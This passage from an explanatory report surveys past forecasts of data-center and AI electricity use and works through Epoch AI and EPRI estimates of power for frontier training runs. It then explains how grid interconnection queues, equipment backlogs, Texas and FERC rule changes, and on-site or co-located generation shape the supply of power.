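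In February 2020, Eric Masanet and colleagues published *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* in *Science*. They estimated that the world's data centers used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%, while computing grew to 6.5 times its earlier level. In *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, co-author Koomey (2020) explained that energy use rose so little because servers had become four times as efficient, the average workload needed a fifth as many of them, and PUE had fallen by 25%. Widely cited extrapolations that missed these gains had shown data-center energy use doubling in a decade and tripling or quadrupling in the next.

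Masanet's group forecast only that efficiency measures then available could keep electricity use roughly flat through one more doubling of computing, if governments and companies continued to pursue them. Computing had doubled about every three years from 2010 to 2018, so at that pace the forecast covered the period to about 2021. In Berkeley Lab's *Data Centers Successful in Energy Efficiency Measures*, Masanet warned of "a possible sharp rise in energy use later this decade".

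Data-center electricity use did then rise. Ifri (2025), a French institute for international relations, puts it at around 200 TWh a year until 2019 and 460 TWh in 2022. The later figure includes cryptocurrency mining, so it exaggerates the increase, but other figures also show growth. American data centers alone used nearly as much in 2024 as Masanet's group had estimated for the whole world in 2018. Data centers' share of world electricity has grown from about 1% to about 1.5%, according to Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*. The International Energy Agency projects 945 TWh in 2030, with AI as the largest single cause of the growth, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Massive AI data center buildouts are squeezing energy supplies*. That would be 4.6 times the 2018 level, close to the growth rate in the extrapolations that Masanet's group had criticized, although those started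 from too high a base. Masanet's group was right that use had been flat and right to warn about future growth, but anyone who remembered only the flat trend would have expected efficiency gains to keep use from rising.

Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, were more optimistic, predicting that the carbon footprint of AI training would level off and then shrink before 2030 if the whole field adopted four practices. More efficient models could cut computation by a factor of 5 to 10, specialized chips could improve performance per watt by a factor of 2 to 5, and cloud data centers could cut energy use by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Building where the grid is clean could cut emissions by a further factor of 5 to 10, but it wouldn't reduce the power a data center needs, so the prediction was much weaker for power than for carbon.

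There was good evidence that AI was becoming more energy-efficient. Between 2017 and 2021, the energy needed to train a language model to a fixed quality fell by a factor of 83. AI accounted for 10% to 15% of Google's energy use in sample weeks from 2019, 2020 and 2021. But Google's total energy use grew from 15.4 TWh in 2020 to 18.3 TWh in 2021, so if AI's share stayed constant, its consumption rose by almost a fifth. Patterson and colleagues showed that a well-known 2019 estimate of the emissions from one search for a better model design was 88 times too high. Errors of that size may have made AI forecasters less receptive to other warnings about energy.

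Early evidence on the prediction was mixed. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 models spanning nine years, found no consistent increase in emissions within each type of task. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that the impacts of training were still growing despite efforts to optimize it. The final training run for Llama 3.1 405B used up to about 36 times as much energy as GPT-3's. The prediction depended on everyone adopting the four practices, so strictly speaking it has not failed. But a forecast of the energy needed for a fixed level of quality was of little use when developers kept training larger models.

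De Vries expected AI's electricity use to grow. In his extreme case, Google answers every search with a chatbot, which would take about 513,000 Nvidia servers and 29 TWh a year, as much electricity as Ireland uses. He considered this unrealistic because Nvidia could not deliver the servers quickly and their $100 billion cost could wipe out the profit from search. For a more realistic projection, he used an estimate that Nvidia would be shipping 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027. At 6.5 to 10.2 kilowatts each, a year's shipments would draw 9.75 to 15.3 GW and could use 85 to 134 TWh annually. He left out cooling and assumed that the servers ran at full power all the time.

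Like Davidson, de Vries thought chip supply would remain the bottleneck, and he expected this to last for several more years. In an interview for Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*, he said that electricity consumption would probably grow slowly at first and might accelerate as server production increased.

De Vries was right about the direction but probably underestimated the amount. His follow-up paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), published under the name de Vries-Gao, based its estimate on the output of chip manufacturers. It put AI at about 20% of data-center electricity and heading for nearly half within about a year, according to TechSpot's *AI could soon consume more electricity than Bitcoin mining and entire countries*. Ifri's estimate from the same year was 10%, so even the current share was uncertain by a factor of two. Epoch AI's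 figure of 30 GW for all AI chips sold as of 2025 comes to about 18 GW for the servers alone. By that measure, the stock of AI servers had passed the top of de Vries's range two years early, although it includes several years of sales by all the major manufacturers and he had projected only one year of Nvidia's.

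## Converting a compute projection into a power requirement

De Vries got from servers to gigawatts by multiplying the number shipped by the power each one draws. Cotra and Davidson projected FLOP, so converting their figures takes more steps. A forecaster has to assume how long the training run lasts and how much computing it gets from each unit of energy:

power = training FLOP ÷ (run length × achieved FLOP per joule)

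A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in one second. If the run length is in seconds, the answer comes out in watts. The last term has four parts:

achieved FLOP per joule = (rated chip speed × utilization) ÷ (rated chip power × overhead)

Rated speed also depends on the number format, meaning how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses to store each number.

### The factors and their trends

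**Chip efficiency.** An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, gives two estimates of how fast this figure improves. Across 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, efficiency rose 26% a year. Across nine widely used AI chips since 2019, it rose 40% a year, with a confidence interval of 30% to 60%. The larger sample gives a statistically firmer estimate, but the smaller one is closer to what AI companies buy. Gains between individual chips vary widely. Nvidia's B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, which came out two years earlier, a gain of 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation AI chip is 67% more efficient than one from about a year before.

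Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs smaller circuits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes about 300 transistors and a 16-bit one about 4,800. The H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. But a developer can make the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit only once, and Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 study that 4-bit training would not become practical. The benefit of that switch is also uncertain, because rounding errors can make training less effective.

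**Utilization.** Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 40% of the rated speed, and EPRI found no clear trend over time. Better software could raise the figure, but larger clusters make it harder to keep every chip busy. Utilization could rise by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

**Overhead.** Nvidia's reference design for a cluster of 1,016 H100s draws 1.4 MW, which is 1.96 times the rated power of the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the power per chip by a PUE of 1.2 and rounded the result to 1,700 watts. Reducing overhead further can save only a limited amount of power, because PUE cannot go below 1 and removing all the overhead inside the servers would save only as much as two or three years of progress in chip efficiency.

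A longer training run needs fewer chips and less power for the same total compute, but it does not save energy. Among notable models since 2010, run length has grown by 20% to 26% a year, depending on the estimate, and many recent frontier runs have lasted around 100 days. EPRI cites a 2022 calculation by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish on the same day with a better model. Competition probably makes the practical limit shorter, and EPRI expects growth in run length to slow to between 10% and 20% a year.

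### Llama 3.1 and a run 5,000 times larger

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, usually rounded to 4 × 10^25, on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. Each chip must have averaged 3.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 39% of its rated speed. At 1,700 watts per chip, that is 2.25 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, about a sixth of the chip's rated efficiency. The formula then gives:

3.8 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ (6.22 × 10^6 seconds × 2.25 × 10^11 FLOP per joule) = 27 MW

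Multiplying 16,000 chips by 1,700 watts gives the same answer in one step. The longer calculation is useful for future runs because nobody knows how many chips they will use or what type.

The result is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. In a later dataset, Epoch AI put the same run at 22 MW. For Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI trained on about 100,000 H100s, that dataset gives 110 MW, EPRI gives 150 MW for the data center, and using 1,700 watts per chip would give 170 MW. These estimates differ mostly in overhead, since the type and rough number of chips are known.

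Epoch AI projected a 2030 training run by assuming that training compute would keep growing 4.1-fold a year. Over six years, compute would grow by a factor of about 4,750, which the study rounded to 5,000, giving a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If nothing else changed, the run would need 5,000 times 27 MW, or about 136 GW, which is more than a quarter of the average output of all American power plants.

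Epoch AI expected three improvements to bring this down:

- Chips become 28% more efficient each year, for a gain of about 4 by 2030.
- Developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, for a gain of 2.
- Runs get 20% longer each year, for a gain of 3, which would make this one last 216 days.

Together they cut the power by a factor of 24, to 5.7 GW, which Epoch AI rounded to 6. Only the first two factors reduce energy use. At full power for 216 days, the run would use about 29 TWh, or 15% of what all American data centers used in 2024.

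### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were in the 5.7 GW calculation. The range for compute growth is EPRI's 90% confidence interval for the trend since 2018.

| Factor | Epoch AI's assumption | Change that raises power | Change that lowers power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of training compute | 4.1-fold a year | 4.9-fold: 16 GW | 3.6-fold: 2.5 GW |
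| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit: 11 GW | 4-bit, if it doubles efficiency again: 2.8 GW |
| Growth of run length | 20% a year | 10%: 9.6 GW | 26%: 4.3 GW |
| Growth of chip efficiency | 28% a year | 23%: 6.5 GW | 40%: 3.0 GW |
| Utilization | 39% | 30%: 7.3 GW | 50%: 4.4 GW |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.4: 6.6 GW | 1.1: 5.2 GW |

The power estimate depends far more on the growth rate of compute than on any other input. A modest difference in the yearly rate compounds to a factor of six by 2030, whereas an error in the PUE changes the estimate by 10% or 20%.

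EPRI points out that changing one factor at a time is a simplification. A developer who can't extend a run may accept a smaller one instead of building a bigger cluster. More efficient chips may lead to larger runs and save no power, especially if power is what limits the developer. In that case, the formula can be reversed to calculate FLOP from the available power. Epoch AI estimates that a 5 GW site with 2030 chips could perform about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days and would need over 300 days to reach 2 × 10^29.

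By late 2026, Epoch AI's assumption about chip energy efficiency looked too cautious. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, and if that continues, the 2030 training run would need about 3 GW. The assumption about compute growth fits the largest runs with published estimates. Training compute rose about 17-fold from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 3 in February 2025, or 4.3-fold a year.

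There is less evidence on number formats. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for part of the training of its V3 model, and Nvidia has also trained a model in 8-bit. But in August 2025 EPRI still described most recent models as 16-bit.

The run length of 216 days is the most doubtful assumption. Grok 3 may have trained for around 120 days, a little over half as long. But in the same study's discussion of chip supply, Epoch AI predicted that runs would probably stay under six months unless hardware or software progress slowed, and neither has. A six-month run would need 6.7 GW instead of 5.7 GW, or about 3.6 GW with the faster improvement in chips.

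EPRI's own forecast is higher, at 4 to 16 GW for the largest run of 2030. It starts from a trend line that reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025. From there, EPRI drew random annual growth rates for compute (around 4.2-fold), efficiency (33% to 52%, including the switch to 8-bit) and run length (10% to 20%). Power grew 2.6-fold a year in the median case, and 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold in the middle 80% of cases. The median is faster than the historical trend mainly because EPRI expects run length to grow more slowly than it has in the past. EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply that much power, but considered the upper end less likely to be achievable.

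### Why power grows more slowly than compute

Dividing one year's values by the previous year's turns the formula into a rule for growth rates:

growth of power = growth of compute ÷ (growth of run length × growth of efficiency)

In EPRI's example, each year compute grows fourfold, run length by 26% and efficiency by 40%, so power grows 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold. Epoch AI found that the power used to train frontier models has grown at a similar rate, 2.1-fold a year, since 2010. Nearly all of that increase came from using more chips, as the power per chip rose only a few percent a year.

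Over the past ten years, better chips reduced the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of 12, shorter number formats by a factor of 8 and longer runs by a factor of 4. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 384, or about 1.8 a year. Developers have few bits left to remove from number formats, however. Without further savings from shorter formats, the other two trends would reduce power by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, and fourfold annual growth in compute would mean 2.7-fold annual growth in power. The gap between the growth rates of compute and power will therefore probably narrow, even if chips keep improving at the same rate.

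A comparison of data centers can ignore run length, because a site's capacity does not depend on how long any job lasts. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for IT power has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity therefore grew 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so computing per watt improved by about 43% a year.

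That matches the 40% estimate for leading chips, but rounding makes the match look closer than it is. Doubling times of 7.5 and 9.5 months would imply efficiency gains of 26% a year, and 6.5 and 10.5 months would imply 63%. An earlier Epoch AI study of AI supercomputers found that performance grew 2.5-fold a year while power doubled, which implies 25%. A range of 25% to 45% a year is reasonable for the next few years.

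### The energy assumption in Cotra's price ceiling

Because electricity sets a minimum price for compute, Cotra's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar implies a minimum efficiency. Epoch AI reports that data centers pay about 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate a dollar buys 11.5 kilowatt-hours, or 41 million joules, and the ceiling requires:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (4.1 × 10^7 joules) = 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP per joule

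This leaves no money for chips, buildings or staff. The efficiency is about 17,000 times the H100's rated efficiency for 16-bit arithmetic, and more than 100,000 times what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1.

It also exceeds the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for CMOS chips, which is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. Dividing that limit by the H100's 16-bit efficiency would suggest that efficiency could improve more than 3,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues give a figure of about 200-fold. The two figures agree if one 16-bit operation counts as 16 four-bit ones. The paper's rule of thumb implies this ratio, since the number of transistors in a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits.

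Cotra's ceiling is therefore about five times the limit if developers can train with 4-bit numbers, and about 85 times the limit if they need 16-bit numbers. With 4-bit numbers, the ceiling is one standard deviation above the paper's central estimate, which makes it unlikely but possible. With 16-bit numbers, it is close to three standard deviations above. To reach the ceiling with 4-bit chips at the central estimate, electricity would have to cost 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour and everything else would have to be free. Realistically, the ceiling assumes that some other technology replaces CMOS.

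The ceiling has little effect on Cotra's forecast dates, so her projected run for 2040, with about 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP for $100 billion, is a more relevant test. If chips improve by 28% a year until then, and the run uses 8-bit numbers and lasts 216 days, it would need about 6 GW, close to the capacity of the Grand Coulee dam. The electricity would cost about $2.7 billion, less than 3% of the budget, but the run would need about six times the power of the largest AI site in November 2026.

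### One training run and all of AI

The calculation so far covers a single training run. AI companies also need power for smaller training runs, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each accounted for roughly a third of AI's power use.

The split between training, inference and experiments varies a lot between companies. In figures from 2022, Facebook devoted 70% of its AI power capacity to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experiments, while Google used 60% of its machine-learning energy for inference and 40% for training. OpenAI's projected 2024 spending was $3 billion on training, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on computing for research. The Facebook and Google figures predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about the current split.

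The largest training run's share of total AI data-center power can vary widely. Epoch AI assumed that the leading company would hold about a third of that power and could put 80% of it into one run. It reached 80% by assuming that serving last year's model takes as much compute as training it did, and that this year's training run is four times larger, so training takes four-fifths of the company's compute. On these assumptions, the largest run could use 26% of all AI power, and a 6 GW run would imply a total of about 23 GW.

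Actual training runs have used a much smaller share of total AI capacity. The data center that trained Grok 3 had a capacity of 150 MW when EPRI estimated worldwide AI capacity at about 10 GW, so the run used at most 1.5% of the total. If a 6 GW run had the same share, the total would be 400 GW. Neither 23 nor 400 GW is a forecast, but the gap shows that a projection for the largest run is little help in estimating the total unless it also includes how computing is divided among companies and uses.

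The power requirement for all of AI is easier to estimate from chips or spending. EPRI estimated that half of the $371 billion that large technology companies planned to invest in AI data centers in 2025 would go to chips. That would buy about 5 million B200s at $30,000 to $40,000 each. Each B200 needs close to 2,000 watts, including overhead, so together they would need 10 GW.

This method uses the price of chips per kilowatt of power they need. An H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts, or $17,600 per kilowatt. A B200 at $35,000 works out to $17,500 per kilowatt. EPRI expects the ratio to stay about the same, because computing per watt and computing per dollar are improving at similar rates. In that case, doubling spending on chips doubles the power they need. In 2024, Epoch AI instead expected prices to fall faster than energy use, so that each dollar of chips would need twice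 as much power by 2030. Cotra and Davidson both projected spending, so under either assumption they could have added power to their models with one more multiplication.

Total power is growing more slowly than power at the largest sites. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power needed for each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. It therefore doubles every 14 months, while power at the largest site doubles every ten.

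Inference can also take less power if each unit of computing does more work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before. Developers could use such gains to save power or to serve more customers instead.

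Inference also needs less power from any single grid connection than training does. A company can send users' requests to many data centers, and each request needs only a small part of one. The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, so most developers have kept them at one site. Google has split runs between data centers in different metropolitan areas, but a developer training at a single site needs the full power supply there before the run can start at full size.

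## How a data center gets its power and what delays it

A developer who wants a gigawatt at one site needs a utility to deliver it, which can take much longer than constructing the buildings. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, new sites faced waits of up to seven years for electricity in 2025, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Latitude Media reports that xAI got its first data center in Memphis, Tennessee, running in 122 days, but the data center had only a tiny grid connection and generated most of its power on site.

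### A one-gigawatt project, step by step

A developer planning a campus with 1 GW of facility power first needs land near a high-voltage line, and preferably near a gas pipeline and fiber-optic cables too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* quotes John Ketchum, head of the utility NextEra, as saying that some sites could readily take 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Even the highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Utilities also worry about building for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt or stop needing the power.

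Next, the developer applies for a connection, and engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator simulate its effect on the grid. The steps are similar across the major American grids, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). In the system impact study, engineers model the hours of highest demand, look for equipment that would overload, and estimate what the upgrades would cost. If the developer decides to continue, engineers work out the physical connection and its cost in a further study. If the developer accepts those results too, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement and the utility starts building.

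Planners usually assume that a data center will draw its full request during those peak hours. In CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, Arushi Sharma Frank explains that if the site has batteries and generators, planners may even add up the worst cases for each piece of equipment. These assumptions protect other customers from blackouts, but they can require new lines and substations for a peak that rarely happens. Frank has an interest in changing how planners do this, as an adviser to Emerald AI, which works to make data centers' power use flexible.

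The table gives rough times for the slower steps.

| Step | Rough time | What can happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Utility studies | 9 months in Texas's 2026 plan, often longer elsewhere | Design, permits, equipment orders |
| Data-center construction | Often 1 to 2 years | Network upgrades |
| Large transformers | 2 to 4 years from order to delivery | Studies, construction |
| Network upgrades | Several years if they include new lines | Construction, equipment deliveries |
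| New gas plant | About 5 years from a turbine order placed in 2025 | All of the above |

The Texas figure comes from LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, which tracks the state's rules. It lists an application deadline of July 10, 2026, and final results on April 9, 2027, although a state audit has since disrupted the schedule. CSIS found in 2025 that the main turbine makers had order backlogs extending past 2028. A plant can take as little as a year to build, but if its owner ordered a turbine in 2025, it was unlikely to run before 2030. Manufacturers also build large transformers and high-voltage switchgear (the breakers and switches that isolate a faulty circuit) to order. The International Energy Agency reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) that supplies of turbines and transformers had tightened over the previous year.

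Since many of these steps overlap, the total wait depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Suppose the study takes nine months, the upgrades take three years after that, and the developer orders transformers with a three-year delivery time on the day of the application. The site can have power after three years and nine months. Cutting the study to two months would save seven months. But if the region also needs a new gas plant that takes five years, a faster study would not shorten the wait. Ordering transformers early helps, but the developer has to commit money before knowing whether the utility will approve the project.

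The last step is energization, when the utility tests the protective equipment and switches on the supply. Texas also requires a stability study, which the grid operator runs every quarter, so a project that misses one may be delayed by three months. Large campuses usually receive power in stages as buildings are ready.

### Finding enough generation

A new connection is of limited use if the region doesn't have enough power plants to meet demand on the hottest or coldest days. Grid operators therefore count only the share of each plant type's capacity that they expect to be available at such times. In the figures CSIS used, PJM, which runs the largest American grid, counts nuclear plants at 95% of their capacity, gas plants at 78%, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%. At those rates, meeting another 1 GW of peak demand takes about 1.05 GW of nuclear capacity, 1.3 GW of gas or 7.7 GW of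 solar.

Record construction is therefore adding less dependable capacity than the totals suggest. American developers added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025 and planned 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Solar makes up 51% of the 2026 plans, batteries 28% and wind 14%. Under PJM's method, the roughly 44 GW of solar would count as less than 6 GW. Batteries help at peak demand, but only until they run down. CSIS estimates that the effective capacity of American power plants has not grown since 2010, because solar and wind have largely replaced coal.

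PJM holds capacity auctions, in which it pays plant owners in advance for a promise to be available. The cost of an auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year. Works in Progress reports that the cost would have been 63% lower if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue for five years or more had been connected. Power for Tomorrow, an electricity policy advocacy group, reports in its *Statement on FERC’s Show Cause Orders* that PJM's latest auction as of June 2026 fell 6.6 GW short of its target. High prices encourage investors to build plants, but those plants still need turbines and grid connections.

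American developers have built gas plants faster than they do now, so the present pace is not a physical limit. They built more than 220 GW between 2001 and 2005, but in 2025 they had about 70 GW in development for completion by 2030, on the broader of two counts CSIS cites. Manufacturers could presumably expand again, but new factories would take time and would pay off only if orders stayed high.

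### The queue for power plants

Large users such as data centers wait in one interconnection queue to draw power from the grid, and power plants wait in another to supply it. A data center developer can therefore have an approved connection and still depend on plants that are years from approval.

News reports often quote the total capacity of power plants waiting in interconnection queues. The American Public Power Association reports that Berkeley Lab counted 2,061 GW of plants and storage in the queues at the end of 2025. The total was 10% lower than a year earlier and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. Gas projects grew by 86% to 253 GW, while solar, storage and wind all shrank. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), by the queue-tracking company Interconnection.fyi, put the total at 1,919 GW in June 2026. S&P Global (2026) put it lower that month, at 1,740 GW, probably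 because it tracks a somewhat different set of projects.

Most of this capacity will never be built. By the end of 2025, only 13% of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020 was operating, and they had withdrawn 75%. At the same rate, the current queue would yield about 270 GW. The total could be higher, because developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025 and the remaining projects may be more likely to be completed. But developers still withdraw more than 40% of the projects that have an interconnection agreement.

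Slow studies encourage some of these requests, because a developer who can't predict the cost of connecting at a given place may apply at several and keep the cheapest. When a project drops out, the upgrades it would have paid for may be removed from the plan, and engineers have to restudy the projects behind it in the queue. In an extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running.

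Grid operators now study many projects together, so one withdrawal matters less. The federal regulator adopted reforms of this kind in 2023, and an appeals court upheld them in July 2026 (Simpser, Bell and Bagshaw, *Energy Law*, 2026). PJM accepted 715 projects totaling over 200 GW into its first reformed study cycle (PJM, *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle*, 2026). Several regions signed record volumes of connection agreements in 2025. Still, the median project signing that year had waited well over three years for its agreement, and the median time from application to operation was more than five years.

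Texas connects power plants faster because it lets them join the grid before all the upgrades are complete, provided they reduce output when lines are full. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee estimates that this saves about two years compared with the rest of the country. Other grids offer a similar option, but most developers turn it down because it disqualifies them from capacity payments.

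### The queue for large users

Requests from large users are even less reliable as a forecast. In October 2025, data centers were seeking 143.5 GW of connections to the grid run by ERCOT, which covers most of Texas. By June 2026 the large-load queue had reached 438 GW, almost 90% of it data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By August it was 474 GW, more than five times ERCOT's record demand of 91.1 GW, set in July 2026.

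A company could join the queue for a grid connection by filling out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. Speculators applied without financing or permits, hoping to profit from a place in the queue. Some developers also apply in several places for a single data center. Real projects can overstate their needs too. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centers typically use only about half of the connection capacity they request.

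Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area, had 795 large-load requests at the end of September 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) reports that they included 293 GW of data centers and 19 GW of other industry, compared with Oncor's record peak of 33.3 GW. Oncor submitted only 45 GW, about a seventh of the total, to ERCOT's new review, and about 10 GW of that was already connected.

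The review, called Batch Zero, considers all qualifying projects of 75 MW or more together, whereas ERCOT used to study large users one at a time. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) explains that projects with enough completed studies can count as "base load" and keep the capacity already assigned to them. Other projects enter as "studied load" and have to wait for the new study to determine how much they get. ERCOT provisionally classed 24 GW of Oncor's 45 GW as base load and 21 GW as studied load.

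James Burke, chief executive of Vistra, which owns power plants in Texas and other states, told investors in November 2026 that load queues were "overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT" (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). But a queue full of doubtful projects can still delay real ones, because engineers have to process the applications and planners may order upgrades for customers who never arrive. ERCOT's forecast of a power shortage in summer 2028 also depends on how many requests it treats as real.

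### Changes in the rules

Local governments can stop a data center by refusing permits or declaring a moratorium, a temporary ban on new projects. On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new data-center connections in the ERCOT area, which covers almost the whole state, until the state had audited the projects in the queue. The audit covers ownership, power and water needs, on-site generation, public subsidies and effects on nearby communities, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

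The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the order could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). State regulators then allowed parts of the process to continue. ERCOT issued its provisional Batch Zero classifications on September 3, about four weeks late, and aimed to complete the audit by December 10. The cost of the pause depends mainly on whether it also delays the final study results.

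The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission. It has little authority over the Texas grid but oversees most other US grids. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting users larger than 20 MW. According to FERC, the proposal might require large users to pay the full cost of the upgrades they need, and possibly allow connection studies to be completed in 60 days for those willing to cut their use when the grid is short of power.

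On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules for large users or propose changes, rather than adopting a single national rule. The orders cover faster studies, cost allocation, data centers with their own generation, new services for flexible users, and studies of power plants that serve nearby data centers. FERC also proposed to define a large load as at least 50 megawatts connected at 69 kilovolts or more, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

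The operators had until August 17 to respond, though they could ask for more time. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders did not change any connection terms. The orders may shorten waits in a few years, but a developer who applied in autumn 2026 still mostly faced the old procedures.

### Making power on the site

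Colossus, xAI's first Memphis data center, could draw only 8 MW from the grid when it began operating in 2024. That was enough for about 4,700 of the 100,000 H100s xAI installed, which together needed about 170 MW. xAI brought in mobile gas turbines to cover the difference, starting with about a dozen and later having 422 MW of turbines on the site.

Mobile turbines cost far more to run per unit of electricity than a large gas plant, but the extra cost can be small compared with the cost of a delay. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a constant 1 GW costs about $760 million a year, so a developer whose on-site generation doubled the price would pay another $760 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that the servers for a 1 GW site cost about $15 billion. If they lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them idle for one year wastes $3 billion, about four times the extra cost of the power.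 A developer who has not yet bought the servers avoids that loss but still loses a year of computing.

Memphis residents complained about air pollution and noise from the turbines. Local officials granted xAI a permit to run some of them until 2027, but at the end of 2025 the company still faced a lawsuit over others that had no permit. Colossus has since obtained more grid power and, according to Epoch AI, uses its generators when demand on the grid is high.

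Building such a supply for a much larger site is harder because it needs a big gas pipeline and, without a grid connection, spare generators for breakdowns and maintenance. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation, although ExxonMobil had announced plans for 1.5 GW of off-grid gas plants for data centers. The International Energy Agency found through satellite tracking that many on-site gas projects were still at an early stage in 2026. AI data centers can change their power use faster than gas plants can easily adjust their output, so developers often add batteries.

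Gas engines and fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, come in smaller units than the turbines in large power plants. A developer can add them a few at a time and avoid the longest turbine backlogs. They still need a gas supply, and a gigawatt requires very many of them. On-site generation can save several years for the first few hundred megawatts, but it probably saves less time as a site grows, because the developer starts to need the same pipelines and large turbines as other developers.

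### Locating beside an existing plant

A data center next to a working power plant can use that plant's electricity, so the developer avoids the wait for a new generator and perhaps for some new lines. But other customers may lose the plant's output when they need it most. In November 2024, FERC refused to let a data center at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania take more power directly from the plant, and it upheld that decision in April 2025.

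In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clearer rules and offer new kinds of service for data centers located beside power plants. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) describes three of these services. Under firm contract demand, a data center reserves a fixed amount of grid power and gets the rest from the plant beside it. Under non-firm contract demand, it can use the grid only when the grid has spare capacity. Interim service lets a data center start with non-firm power and switch to ordinary service once the utility finishes its upgrades.

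Interim service could save the developer most of the wait for upgrades. The data center needs equipment that keeps its power use within the agreed limit. The service would end after a second failure to obey an instruction to cut demand, or a second fault in the control equipment. PJM proposed to start all three services in June 2029, citing the work needed on its markets and software, but FERC called the matter urgent and asked PJM to consider an earlier date.

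Texas has approved a second data center, of 260 MW, beside the Goodnight wind farm, on the condition that both data centers cut their use when the grid needs the wind farm's power. The developer, Crusoe, objected that it would have to cut 525.5 MW of use to free at most 265.5 MW of wind power. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* reports that regulators rejected the objection in July 2026 because both data centers use the same connection, so cutting only one might not free the wind farm's capacity. Building a data center beside a power plant saves time mainly for a developer who accepts interruptions or can find a plant whose power other customers don't need.

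### Cutting demand at peak hours

A data center can make this bargain without a power plant next door. The grid has spare capacity most of the time because utilities build it for a few hours of extreme demand. In 2025, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much new demand the grid could serve if large users agreed to cut back during those hours.

They took several years of hourly demand records for 22 large grid areas and added the same amount of new demand to every hour. Whenever the total would have exceeded the highest level the area had already served in that season, they assumed the new users would cut their use by the excess. They then raised the new demand until these cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity the new users could have consumed in a year.

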